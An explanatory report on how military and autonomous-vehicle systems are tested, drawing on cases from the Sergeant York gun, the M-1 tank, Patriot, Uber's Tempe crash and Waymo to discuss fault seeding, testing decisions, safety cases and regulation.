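The US Army's DIVAD, also called the Sergeant York, was a pair of radar-directed, computer-controlled guns on a tank chassis. Its three-person crew was meant to protect tanks from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The Army wanted it quickly, so it chose parts that had already worked in other weapons and scheduled less testing than usual before production. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, explains that the production orders depended on calendar dates rather than test results.

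The early trials looked good at the time. Moyer's 2010 MIT thesis, *Testing and Evaluation of Military Systems in a High Stakes Environment*, reports that after a short test in the winter of 1981–82, a general told Congress the gun had met 11 of 12 requirements. The Army ordered the first guns in May 1982. It released the complete operational results only after that decision, according to Senate testimony by the Pentagon's inspector general that GAO summarised in 1985.

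The Army had put off tests for electromagnetic interference, cold-weather performance and durability under battlefield stress. It had also not fully evaluated how well soldiers could operate and maintain the gun, or how well it would protect a larger force.

In one durability test, the Army planned to fire 15,000 rounds from a gun and drive it 4,000 miles. The Army ran out of time after about 3,600 rounds, and the gun broke down so often that it covered less than 300 miles. Connor (1984), a GAO official, told the Senate that in its summary for Congress, the Army reported only that it had held fewer test events than planned.

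The gun's first realistic battlefield test took place between April and June 1985, in the fourth year of production. It had recently met 141 of its 163 contract specifications in a separate test under controlled conditions. But in the mock battles, helicopters stayed beyond its range and fired on the troops it was protecting. It was ready for use no more than 64% of the time, against a requirement of 90%. The defense secretary's new test office judged it ineffective, and the secretary cancelled it that August, after the contractor had delivered 64 of the planned 614 guns. By then the programme had cost $1.8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Research, Testing, Production Phases Overlap* (1985).

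Army evaluators disagreed about the results of the same 51 trials. The standard was that friendly losses to air attack should be at least 27% lower with the new gun than with the old one. One group found the new gun ineffective. Another excluded some of the trials because it judged that the aircraft in them posed no threat, and concluded that the gun had met the standard. The exclusions may have been justified, but a reviewer should ask for the results with and without those trials, and for a rule on exclusions written before the trials began.

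The gun's short range was a design failure, but the testing also failed, because nobody tested the gun against helicopters beyond its range until the factory was already building it. A few mock attacks in 1981 would probably have exposed the problem.

Moyer treats the gun as basically sound and argues that the Army lost it because it lacked the test data to answer critics. That argument is hard to accept for 1985, when the gun finally had a realistic test and did badly. However, John Krings, the head of the new test office, called the limitations of that test's live firings in June "significant" (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

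### The M-1 tank failed more tests

The Army was developing the M-1 tank at about the same time and in a similar hurry, and started production before the tests had finished. Moyer compares how much testing the two weapons had.

| | DIVAD durability test | M-1's second operational test |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds planned | 15,000 | 2,500 |
| Rounds fired | about 3,600 | 4,689 |
| Miles planned | 4,000 | 12,500 |
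| Miles driven | under 300 | 19,097 |

(Moyer dates the DIVAD figures to July 1984, but the Army had already reported that test to Congress early in the year.)

The M-1's extra miles were useful because they exposed faults. GAO's *Major Deficiencies Disclosed in Testing of the Army's XM-1 Tank* (1979) reports that the tank averaged 104 miles between failures, against a goal of 272, and recommends delaying production. The tracks had also come off in deep sand during the trials. Engineers redesigned the parts, and the Army drove five modified tanks 6,000 miles each to check that this and other repairs had worked.

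But some of the M-1's tests were easier. The defense secretary ordered special trials at Fort Knox in 1979, and the average distance between failures that would stop a combat mission rose to 299 miles. Sheley (1981), also of GAO, told Congress that these trials were less stressful than the operational tests and that the tanks had received far more maintenance than they would get in combat. In the next round, the tanks averaged 304 miles at one site and 251 at another, short of the 320-mile goal.

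The Army's figures also left out crew errors, maintenance errors and any breakdown that someone could repair within 30 minutes. When GAO counted every unplanned stop for maintenance, the tanks at those two sites averaged about 30 miles between stops. Tanks sampled at a third site averaged 89 miles, but they were nearly new, with an average of only 284 miles driven. The delivery company could make the same mistake by testing only new vehicles with clean sensors and fresh brakes.

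The M-1's engine and transmission never reached their durability goal in these tests. The Army wanted a 50% chance that a tank would run 4,000 miles without a major replacement, and in 1982 GAO put the latest result at 37%. The Army pressed for full production anyway. That was a risk, but the people taking it knew from testing how far short the tank fell. The officials who ordered DIVAD in 1982 had no comparable evidence about how it would perform in battle.

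### The Patriot problem that earlier tests had found

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computers classify each target partly by how it flies and partly by whether it sends back the coded radio signal that identifies a friendly aircraft. In automatic mode, Patriot can fire unless an operator stops it.

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. A third battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which attacked the battery's radar. Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. If so, two of the 11 targets they destroyed were friendly.

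A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, investigated the Patriot missile system from August 2003 to June 2004. Its full report is classified, but it published a summary. According to SpaceNews, the main findings were that the batteries had too much autonomy, the identification systems worked poorly, and nobody could combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

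The board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of operational testing, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests in the early 1990s had already found communications problems in telling friend from foe. The tests worked in this respect, but the Defense Department failed to repair the problem adequately and kept using the system for a decade.

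Other parts of the accident might have needed a new test. The Army had prepared Patriot crews for heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 there were few missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. The two aircraft lost to mistaken shots amount to one for every 20,500 flights. Under the zero-failure formula, a test would need more than 61,000 friendly flights without a mistaken shot to show a lower rate, and no exercise could provide that many.

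A much shorter staged test could have recreated the conditions in which the Tornado was lost. The British board of inquiry found that Patriot's criteria were too broad, so it classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The battery was working alone, without its full communications equipment, and the crew had about a minute to decide. Testers could have had a friendly aircraft descend, with its identification signal switched off, towards a battery that had no live missiles and no contact with headquarters.

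### The supervisor in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in findings published in 2019.

| Seconds before impact | What the car's software did |
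|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changed the classification repeatedly and discarded her earlier path each time |
| 1.2 | Recognised a collision risk, but held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |
| 0 | Hit her at 39 mph |

The car was about 110 metres away when it first detected her. At its speed of about 44 mph, hard braking takes less than 30 metres, plus about 20 metres for each second of delay. Even a slow reaction would have left room to stop.

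The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing the road away from a crossing. Uber had added the one-second pause because false alarms were making the car brake unnecessarily. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, so only the operator could brake during the pause. The operator had been looking at a phone, and Uber had cut the crew from two people to one several months earlier.

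The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, among other factors. The accident involved failures of design, supervision and testing. A closed-track trial with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road after dark would almost certainly have exposed the fault in one evening, as long as the operator did not intervene.

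In the 18 months before the accident, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. That record might have looked reassuring, but it reflected the software and the operator together, so it couldn't show what the software would do when the operator looked away.

### Why a good average and repeated failures can both be true

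Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but in 2025 and 2026 they repeatedly failed in situations a careful driver would be expected to handle. The table draws mainly on Stillman and News Anyway, and the tests are only suggestions.

| Situation | What happened | A test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | Cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for them | Stopped buses seen from every direction, sometimes partly hidden by traffic |
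| Construction zones | Cars drove through them at speed, and Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway service | Lane closures with many layouts of cones and signs, at full speed |
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Cars stalled in the streets | A whole fleet with every signal dark and the usual number of remote staff |
| San Francisco, 4 July 2026 | Cars stuck in the holiday traffic blocked lanes and trapped shuttle buses that were carrying thousands of people | Simulated crowds and street closures, then a drill at a smaller event |
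| Emergency scenes | Cars drove into them, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flares, smoke and cones | Staged scenes with a real fire crew |

The last row comes from NHTSA's letter of 8 July 2026 to the main developers, which describes failures by driverless vehicles in general, not only Waymo's. In an accompanying statement, the agency called the problem a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the vehicles lacked an ability they needed, even if every part was working. It planned to meet the developers by the end of July to hear their solutions.

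An average can hide such failures because unusual conditions make up few of the miles. Suppose one mile in 1,000 involves unusual conditions, and the cars have ten times as many injury crashes as human drivers on those miles. Adding them would reduce Waymo's advantage in injury crashes only from 82% to 81%.

Many of the failures also never appear in a crash count, since a car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody.

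A count of such failures has the opposite weakness, because it omits the times the cars behaved correctly. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, so the count alone isn't enough to tell whether Waymo's cars do it more often.

A failure that recurs after a repair is stronger evidence that the trials were too easy. By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed its school buses since the start of the school year. The district said five of these happened after Waymo reported updating its software to solve the problem. Outsiders can't tell which bus tests Waymo ran before the cars entered service. But if Waymo tested the update with school buses and found no violations, those tests were too easy or too narrow.

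The power cut exposed a different weakness, in how the fleet worked as a whole. Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

The delivery company could have the same problem with only 20 vehicles. Suppose that during a power cut each vehicle drives for four minutes between requests for help, and that one remote worker needs 30 seconds to answer each request. A test of a single vehicle would show a wait of only 30 seconds, even if it were repeated 1,000 times. With all 20 on the road, the worker can answer only two requests a minute, so each vehicle gets one answer every ten minutes. It would drive for four of those minutes and stand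 in the road for the other six.

### Signs that a reviewer can check

A reviewer can find out whether trials were too easy without waiting for an accident. Each sign below is a reason to ask for particular records, though none is proof.

**The trials found no failures.** In the matched tests described earlier, the delivery vehicle failed 16 of 300 random track runs. Suppose the company repairs it and the next 100 runs produce no failures. Without improvement, the chance of that result would be about 0.4%, so either the repairs worked or the new runs were easier. The reviewer can ask the company to test the old software on the same 100 runs. If it also passes all of them, the runs were probably easier.

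**The test conditions were narrower than the operating domain.** The company can count its runs under each condition its claim covers and show which conditions have none. If the track staff go home at five, there may be no winter runs after dark. The reviewer should also ask about conditions that nobody listed, such as worn brakes, several vehicles at once, or a busy remote worker.

**Someone kept correcting the system.** The extra maintenance at Fort Knox is one example, and an attendant who stops a vehicle before it gets into trouble is another. Suppose the delivery vehicles complete 20,000 supervised miles without a collision, but the attendants stop them 40 times. If replays suggest that four of those stops prevented a collision, the vehicles would have had about 200 collisions per million miles on their own. Even if only one in ten injured someone, the injury rate would be 20 times the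 limit in the company's claim.

**The engineers tuned the system on the same tests.** After the Tempe accident, Uber simulated the crash with its revised software and reported that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. The company was right to check this, but engineers can adjust software until it passes any one known case. A reviewer should ask for new cases of the same kind that the engineers have never seen. If the software passes all 200 old cases but only 188 of 200 new ones, the 94% pass rate on the new cases is the better guide to how it will perform in the field.

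**The system fails in service in ways that the tests didn't cover.** The company can list every failure on the street and note whether a similar test existed. If seven of the last ten had no matching test, adding seven tests isn't enough, because the next failure will probably be different again. The company should look for what the failures have in common. In many of Waymo's, a bus's stop sign, a row of cones, a dark signal or a fire crew had temporarily changed the usual rules of the street. That suggests testing a much wider range of such situations, including some that haven't caused trouble yet.

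### Planting known faults

The most direct check is to run the trials on a system that ought to fail. In *fault seeding*, one group plants known faults in a copy of the system, and the testers run their usual trials without knowing what the faults are. The share of faults they catch measures how good the trials are.

For example, the group could add half a second to a delivery vehicle's reaction time. At 25 mph, this increases its stopping distance from 21.2 metres to 26.8. If the testers place a dummy 40 metres away, both versions stop in time, so the trial doesn't distinguish them. At 24 metres, only the version without the delay stops in time.

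Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed in the early 1970s that testers could also use planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. The formula is

real faults in total = real faults found × faults planted / planted faults found

Suppose the group plants 20 faults, and the trials catch 15 of them along with nine unknown real faults. The estimated total is 9 × 20/15, or 12 real faults, so about three remain undetected. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many of the next catch have marks.

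The estimate is rough because only 20 faults were planted. Catching 15 of them is consistent with a true catch rate from 51% to 91%, so between one and nine real faults may remain. Even if the trials caught all 20, the company could be 95% confident only that they catch more than 86% of faults like the planted ones.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, and this is the more serious weakness. If the trials catch real faults only half as often as planted ones, the nine real faults they found suggest a total of 24, with 15 remaining. The people who plant the faults may also overlook the same things as the testers. A group that has never thought about kerbs, for example, won't plant a fault that appears only on a street without them.

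The company can partly check whether its trials were too easy by deliberately introducing known faults and seeing whether the vehicle then fails. It can restore faults that its vehicles had before earlier repairs, especially any that first appeared on the street. It can also copy faults involved in other companies' accidents, for instance by making the software discard a pedestrian's path whenever the classification changes, as Uber's did. For a neural network, engineers can train a copy without any pictures of children, or without any streets that lack kerbs, and see whether it fails the trials.

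The group should plant most of the faults one at a time, since one fault can hide another. A vehicle that brakes at every shadow may never get close enough to a pedestrian to show that it can't recognise one. The faults the trials miss are often more useful than the estimate, because each points to a condition the testers need to add or make harder.

Companies can test supervisors in a similar way. Airport X-ray machines sometimes add a fake weapon to the image of a bag to check whether the screener is paying attention. On a closed track, the delivery company could make a vehicle ignore a dummy without warning the attendant, and time how long the attendant takes to stop it. Uber could have measured its operators' attention this way before relying on one person to brake.

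Copies of the software with planted faults must never reach a public street. The company should keep them on separate vehicles or in simulation, and check before every release that the software is identical to the version without those faults.

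## Deciding whether to field, restrict or keep testing

Even thorough trials leave the delivery company with some doubt about its vehicles. It can put them into service anyway, restrict them to certain streets or weather, or keep testing. Either a hasty release or a needless delay could lead to injuries. Further testing is worth doing only if the results could change the decision.

### What a million more miles could reveal

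Suppose the company is 80% sure that its vehicles will have 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. It sees a 20% chance that they have a hidden fault, which would raise the rate to 3. The average is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.0

This is the assumed rate for a careful van driver. The fleet is probably twice as safe as the vans, but on average the company should expect no improvement from releasing it now.

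The company could instead treat the first million miles on the street as a test and then decide. A sound fleet has a 61% chance of driving that far without an injury crash, and a faulty one has a 5% chance. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.61 ≈ 0.49 for a sound fleet that passes and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 for a faulty one that passes. After a clean test, the company can therefore be 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.01) = 98% sure that the fleet is sound.

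| Injury crashes in the test | Chance of this result | Chance that the fleet is sound | Average rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 98% | 0.55 |
| One | 27% | 89% | 0.77 |
| Two or more | 23% | 31% | 2.2 |

About half of such tests will include a crash. A single crash makes it somewhat more likely that the fleet is sound, because a faulty fleet would average three crashes. If the company rejected the fleet after any crash, it would reject a sound one 39% of the time.

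Suppose the vehicles would drive ten million miles before the company replaced them. If the company releases them and never reconsiders, it should expect ten injury crashes, the same as with the vans. If it goes back to vans after two or more crashes in the first million miles, it should expect about 7.4. The test therefore reduces the expected number of injury crashes by 2.6, which decision theorists would call its *expected value of information*. No test could prevent more than four on average, because even a company that knew from the start whether the fleet was sound would still expect six.

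After a clean million miles, the company has much less left to learn. If it took the vehicles off the street for another 500 days of track testing, the vans would drive the next million miles instead and have about 0.45 more injury crashes than the fleet would. Even if the track tests were certain to reveal a hidden fault, they would prevent only about 0.32 injury crashes over the remaining eight million miles. An equally reliable one-month track test would add about 0.03 injury crashes and prevent about 0.36, so it would still be worth doing.

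The starting figure of 80% is a judgement, and a sceptical resident might say 50%. After a test with no crashes, the resident's average would be 0.69, so the resident and the company would both favour release. After two or more crashes, both would oppose it. They would disagree only after exactly one crash, when the resident's average would be 1.3 and the company's 0.77. They could agree in advance what to do in that case, such as driving another half a million miles.

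### Restricting the fleet instead of waiting

If the company has some idea which conditions are dangerous, a restriction can reduce the risk without delaying the launch. Suppose a tenth of the miles are driven in rain at night, where simulator and track results differed earlier, and the hidden fault appears only in those conditions. A faulty fleet would then have 25.5 injury crashes per million miles on rainy nights and 0.5 at other times. If the company used vans on rainy nights instead, the fleet's rate would be 0.5 with or without the fault, and the fleet would still run nine-tenths of the service.

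The company may be wrong about where the fault appears. If it is only 70% sure that any fault would be confined to wet nights, the average rate under the restriction is 0.65, still well below the vans' 1.0. But a restriction chosen without regard to where the fault is likely to appear may do little. Keeping the vehicles off the busiest street, for example, wouldn't help much if the fault is in how they detect people in the dark.

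### Planning several quarters ahead

A company can also plan its tests over several quarters and adjust the plan as results come in. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, model this as a *Markov decision process*, a series of choices in which each action, together with chance, determines the next situation. The situation is the number of hazardous events and the amount of testing so far, and the action is how much to test in the next quarter.

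The manufacturer's belief about the event rate is a *gamma distribution* with parameters α and β and an average of α/β. After k events in n more units of testing, α becomes α + k and β becomes β + n. In the main example, the limit is 1 and the manufacturer starts with an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1, so β = 0.5/0.1 = 5 and α = 0.5 × 5 = 2.5.

If one unit is a million miles, the delivery company would count its earlier evidence as 2.5 injury crashes in five million miles. It would start 92% sure of meeting its limit and reach 95% after a little over half a million test miles without an injury crash. If it had one such crash during testing, it would need about two million test miles in total to reach 95%, compared with 4.7 million without the earlier evidence.

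In the model, the manufacturer receives a reward once it is confident enough that the system meets the limit, and a penalty for each hazardous event along the way. In the main example, the reward equals the penalty for 19 events. Morton and colleagues calculate the best action for every possible record in the last quarter, then work backwards to the first quarter.

They draw several conclusions from the resulting plans:

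- A manufacturer with only one quarter left should stop testing if its observed rate is above the limit. Continuing would make sense only if success were worth at least 1,800 events at 95% confidence, or about 25,000 at 99%.
- With several quarters left, it can make sense to continue in a few such cases, mainly when the manufacturer has done little testing so far or expects the system to improve.
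- Patient manufacturers test in smaller amounts but are willing to continue with worse records. When the model gave future rewards full weight instead of halving them each quarter, the average amount per quarter fell from 3.2 units to 2.2, and the share of records that justified more testing rose from 9% to 13%.
- Earlier evidence doesn't always reduce the testing required. If it suggests a rate only slightly below the limit, with moderate uncertainty, the manufacturer may need more tests than if it had no such evidence.
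- Manufacturers should test most when the observed rate is low but still uncertain.

The last conclusion fits the delivery example, where the first million miles were worth far more than the second. But the model describes only the manufacturer's problem. It has no penalty for injuries that a bad system causes after it passes, or that the old vans cause during the delay. A regulator has to take those harms into account when setting the limit and the required confidence. Morton and colleagues also leave out the cost of tests and assume that testing covers the operating domain evenly.

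The allowance for improvement needs particular care because a company that expects its next repair to work can use that expectation to justify more driving with vehicles that have already had too many crashes. A regulator should ask how often the company's past repairs worked.

### The cost of waiting for a nearly perfect car

Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote *Driving to Safety*, later wrote *The Enemy of Good* (2017) with David Groves. They compared how many people would die on American roads if driverless cars went on sale when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with how many would die if regulators waited until the cars were 75% or 90% safer.

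Their model estimates deaths in each year with and without driverless cars. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list what the user has to supply:

- how much people would drive without the new cars, and how much more or less they drive with them
- how much safer ordinary cars become
- when and how widely people adopt driverless cars
- how safe driverless cars are at first and how quickly they improve
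- whether cars already on the road can receive the improvements

The model doesn't predict any of these. It only calculates what follows from them.

Kalra and Groves modeled 500 possible futures. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the 10% policy saved more lives in the long term than either stricter policy under every combination they tried, in many cases more than half a million. It also did better in the short term under nearly all of them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples.

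| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that time, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the first example, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the late ones go on sale. However, Kalra and Groves say the 10% threshold may be too permissive, given what people expect of machines, and suggest a middle ground.

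### What the result depends on

Much of this result follows from the assumptions. If the cars are safer than human drivers on the day they go on sale, and if selling them early doesn't slow their improvement or put people off them, early release can hardly increase deaths overall. The dispute is about whether those conditions hold.

Nobody could confirm the 10% figure before release. By the formula in *Driving to Safety*, it would take about 51 billion miles to show that a fleet has 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success. It would take about 0.6 billion miles to show that a fleet with 75% fewer deaths was better than human drivers. In practice, a policy of releasing cars that are 10% better would mean releasing cars that somebody believes are 10% better, and some would be worse than human drivers. Kalra says people still need a way to tell when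 a car has reached a given level of safety.

It is also uncertain whether release speeds up learning. RAND argues that cars improve faster when they drive more miles on more kinds of road. But engineers still have to notice and fix each fault, and Waymo's cars kept passing school buses illegally after an update meant to stop them. A large fleet on familiar streets may also reveal little that a smaller one hasn't. The case for early release is strongest for rare events that only a large fleet will encounter, and weakest for faults that a good track test could reveal.

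Early crashes can also damage public trust. Kalra acknowledges that a backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry and so lead to the greatest loss of life in the long run. Suppose the delivery vehicles now have 0.9 injury crashes per million miles, and two more years of work would cut the rate to 0.5, whether the vehicles spend that time on the street or on a track. Releasing them now would prevent about 0.15 injury crashes over the two years. If the council then banned them for good, the district would lose the better version, which would have prevented about 4.25 injury crashes over the next 8.5 million miles. Early release would therefore do more harm than good if it raised the chance of a ban by more than about 3.5 percentage points.

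If the vehicles could improve only on the street, the company would gain nothing by waiting to field them. People should settle whether the vehicles can improve elsewhere before arguing about thresholds.

Others object that lower total harm doesn't settle who should bear the risk. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls a reduction in overall harm "only the starting point, not the final answer". A driverless car may hit a pedestrian whom a human driver would have avoided, and who never chose to take part in the car's training. That risk is harder to justify when the car is compared with an average driver, because on Goodall's figures a car that is 10% better than average would still crash about a third more often than a sober, attentive driver.

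RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless car. It said that neither he nor the companies influenced the report, which went through peer review. His connection to the industry is a good reason to examine the report's assumptions closely, but not to reject its calculations, since readers can change the assumptions and run the model themselves.

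### How a safety case joins the evidence

The delivery company has proofs, simulations, track tests and street records, and no single calculation combines them all. In a safety case, the company would state its main claim, divide it into smaller claims, and give evidence for each. Engineers often draw this argument as a diagram in *goal structuring notation*, with each claim branching into the claims that support it and each branch ending in evidence.

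For the company's limit of one injury crash per million miles, part of the case might look like this.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor can stop the vehicle within 21.2 metres on a dry road | A proof, plus measurements of the brakes | Do worn brakes still slow it at 4 m/s²? |
| The sensor misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 | 30,000 track encounters without a miss | How many of those pedestrians were child-sized? |
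| The simulator agrees with the track | 300 matched runs | Does it agree in rain at night? |
| The trials would expose a serious fault | The testers caught 15 of 20 planted faults | Which five did they miss, and why? |
| The vehicles do well in ordinary traffic | A million street miles without an injury crash | Which software drove those miles, and how often did an attendant step in? |

The evidence for one claim often supports an assumption behind another. The proof covers every speed up to 25 mph but assumes that the sensor works. The track tests check the sensor, but only with the kinds of pedestrians the testers thought of. The street miles include kinds nobody thought of, but too few pedestrians to provide much evidence about rare events.

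A case can leave a lot of doubt even when each of its claims is convincing. If each of the five claims is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. If they aren't independent, the chance could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how far the doubts overlap.

### How reviewers attack one

A reviewer can start by checking the evidence, for instance by asking to see the track logs, and then ask whether the evidence, if true, supports the claim. The 30,000 encounters may all have happened as recorded, but if none of the dummies was in a wheelchair, they are not evidence of how the system behaves around people who are.

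It also helps to ask whether the main claim could be false even if every supporting claim were true. Here it could, because a cyclist might ride into the back of a vehicle that has stopped for a plastic bag, and only the street miles would give any sign of how often that happens. The company has to either add a claim about needless stops or explain why they don't matter.

Reviewers should also look for assumptions that several branches share. If the company ran its sensor tests, matched runs and trials with planted faults on the same track, and that track has kerbs everywhere, the lack of testing on roads without kerbs weakens three of the five claims.

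The greatest danger with a safety case is that the people who write and check it already believe its conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 independent review found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for so long. The fire hazard had been there for decades, and a careful safety case should have exposed it.

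For this reason a reviewer needs to be independent of the developer and to get credit for finding problems. In testimony to Congress, Koopman (2023) called for independent assessment, active regulatory oversight and access to the courts. He also said that no independently vetted data showed that automated driving improved safety. The insurance institute's study has since provided some such data for Waymo, but not for the industry as a whole.

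### What nine companies do in practice

Developers don't share a rule for when to stop testing. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people for about an hour each. They work in development or testing at nine different companies, in six countries, that develop or test automated driving. None described a single criterion for sufficient testing.

Some testers compare results with requirements set before a round of tests. Others look at coverage, success rates or mileage, or keep testing until new driving data no longer surprise them. Two rely partly on engineering experience when the numbers are inconclusive, and two said time and resources also affect how much they test. One treats official certification tests as a minimum and the record of human drivers as a higher standard.

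The analyst who described using goal structuring notation said that it doesn't settle what "safe enough", the goal at the top of the diagram, should mean. Defining it may take ethical and legal judgement as well as engineering. Two other analysts said that the usual safety arguments are harder to make for software that has learned its behaviour, because making them means justifying the choice of scenarios and the realism of the simulator.

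One tester described critical failures that happen occasionally and that nobody can reproduce. The interviewees had no general solution to this. When a company decides whether to release a system, it should count these failures even though no one can show what caused them, because nobody has repaired them.

Nine interviews can't show how common any of these practices are. Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine people through existing contacts and didn't inspect the companies' tests. But the lack of an agreed criterion is believable, partly because it doesn't flatter the people who reported it. Without one, a developer's statement that testing is "complete" means little unless the developer explains what would have made it incomplete.

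### Who decides about weapons

The main American rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, from design to use, are in the Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive requires tests of both hardware and software. It also requires training that helps operators understand what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions, and controls that are "readily understandable to trained operators".

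The Department of Defense also requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless a weapon is specifically exempt. The first review is useful because officials can reject a bad idea before anyone spends money developing it. The Sergeant York shows how hard it is to stop a weapon once it is in production.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense concluded from a Pentagon statement that either no weapon had met the conditions for review or any that had met them had received a waiver. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of waivers, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises.

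CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but it isn't clear from public reports whether a new version has come into force.

Any revision will have to define "autonomous weapon", because the definition determines which systems get the extra review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the existing definitions need only an update. CSIS would go further and treat the whole chain of software that finds, selects and attacks a target as a weapon in its own right. Otherwise, officials might review a missile but not the software that chooses where to send it.

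### Who decides about road vehicles

The UN's global regulation on automated driving relies on a safety case, and who judges it depends on where the vehicle is sold. In the European Union, a government authority must approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a company could put one on the road before any official has accepted its safety case.

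The United States voted for the regulation in June 2026 and must now put the text through its own rule-making process, so the regulation doesn't yet bind American developers.

China is writing a mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no person within their operating domain. The delivery vehicles would be Level 4. In July, Huang (2026) reported in *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* that the standard was still going through approval.

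| | Who decides | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Senior defence officials, for weapons without an exemption | Tests of hardware and software, plus reviews before development and deployment | 2023 version, with an update due by 3 September 2026 |
| UN regulation | An approval authority, or the manufacturer where it certifies its own vehicles | A safety case, safety management and monitoring after release | US voted in favour in June 2026; national rules still have to follow |
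| Chinese standard | The national government sets the requirements | Compliance with the standard | In approval in July 2026 |

Road regulators are separate from the companies they regulate, although they depend on those companies for most of their data. The Defense Department orders, tests, approves and uses its own weapons, and much of the evidence is secret. Civilians near a battlefield also have even less say than the pedestrians in the delivery company's district. Independent testers inside the department and reports to Congress therefore matter more for weapons than similar checks do for cars.

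### When a rival may field first

Unlike a delivery company, a military can argue for shorter tests on the grounds that soldiers may die if an enemy fields a better weapon while their own side is still testing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, warns that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon says a person still makes every critical decision.

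The same concern about delay already affects approvals. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that defend against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. When tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim approval while the longer paperwork continues. They must also reuse test results from other parts of the department, and can't repeat a safety review unless a change to the system creates new risks. In November, Vincent's *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) reported that Hegseth had reissued the guidance.

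Counting delay as a harm and refusing to run the same test twice are both sensible. But the memo requires a signed explanation for every rejected request, and ExecutiveGov mentions no similar requirement for approvals. An official who is unsure will find it easier to approve. Requiring a signed reason for both decisions would remove that bias and add little work.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls it risky to field systems as fast as possible for fear of losing to China. He warns that some won't work as intended and that the enemy will try to defeat them. He expects military AI to need updates within hours or days during a war, so he isn't asking for the old, slow tests. He suggests training people to test it in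 their own units.

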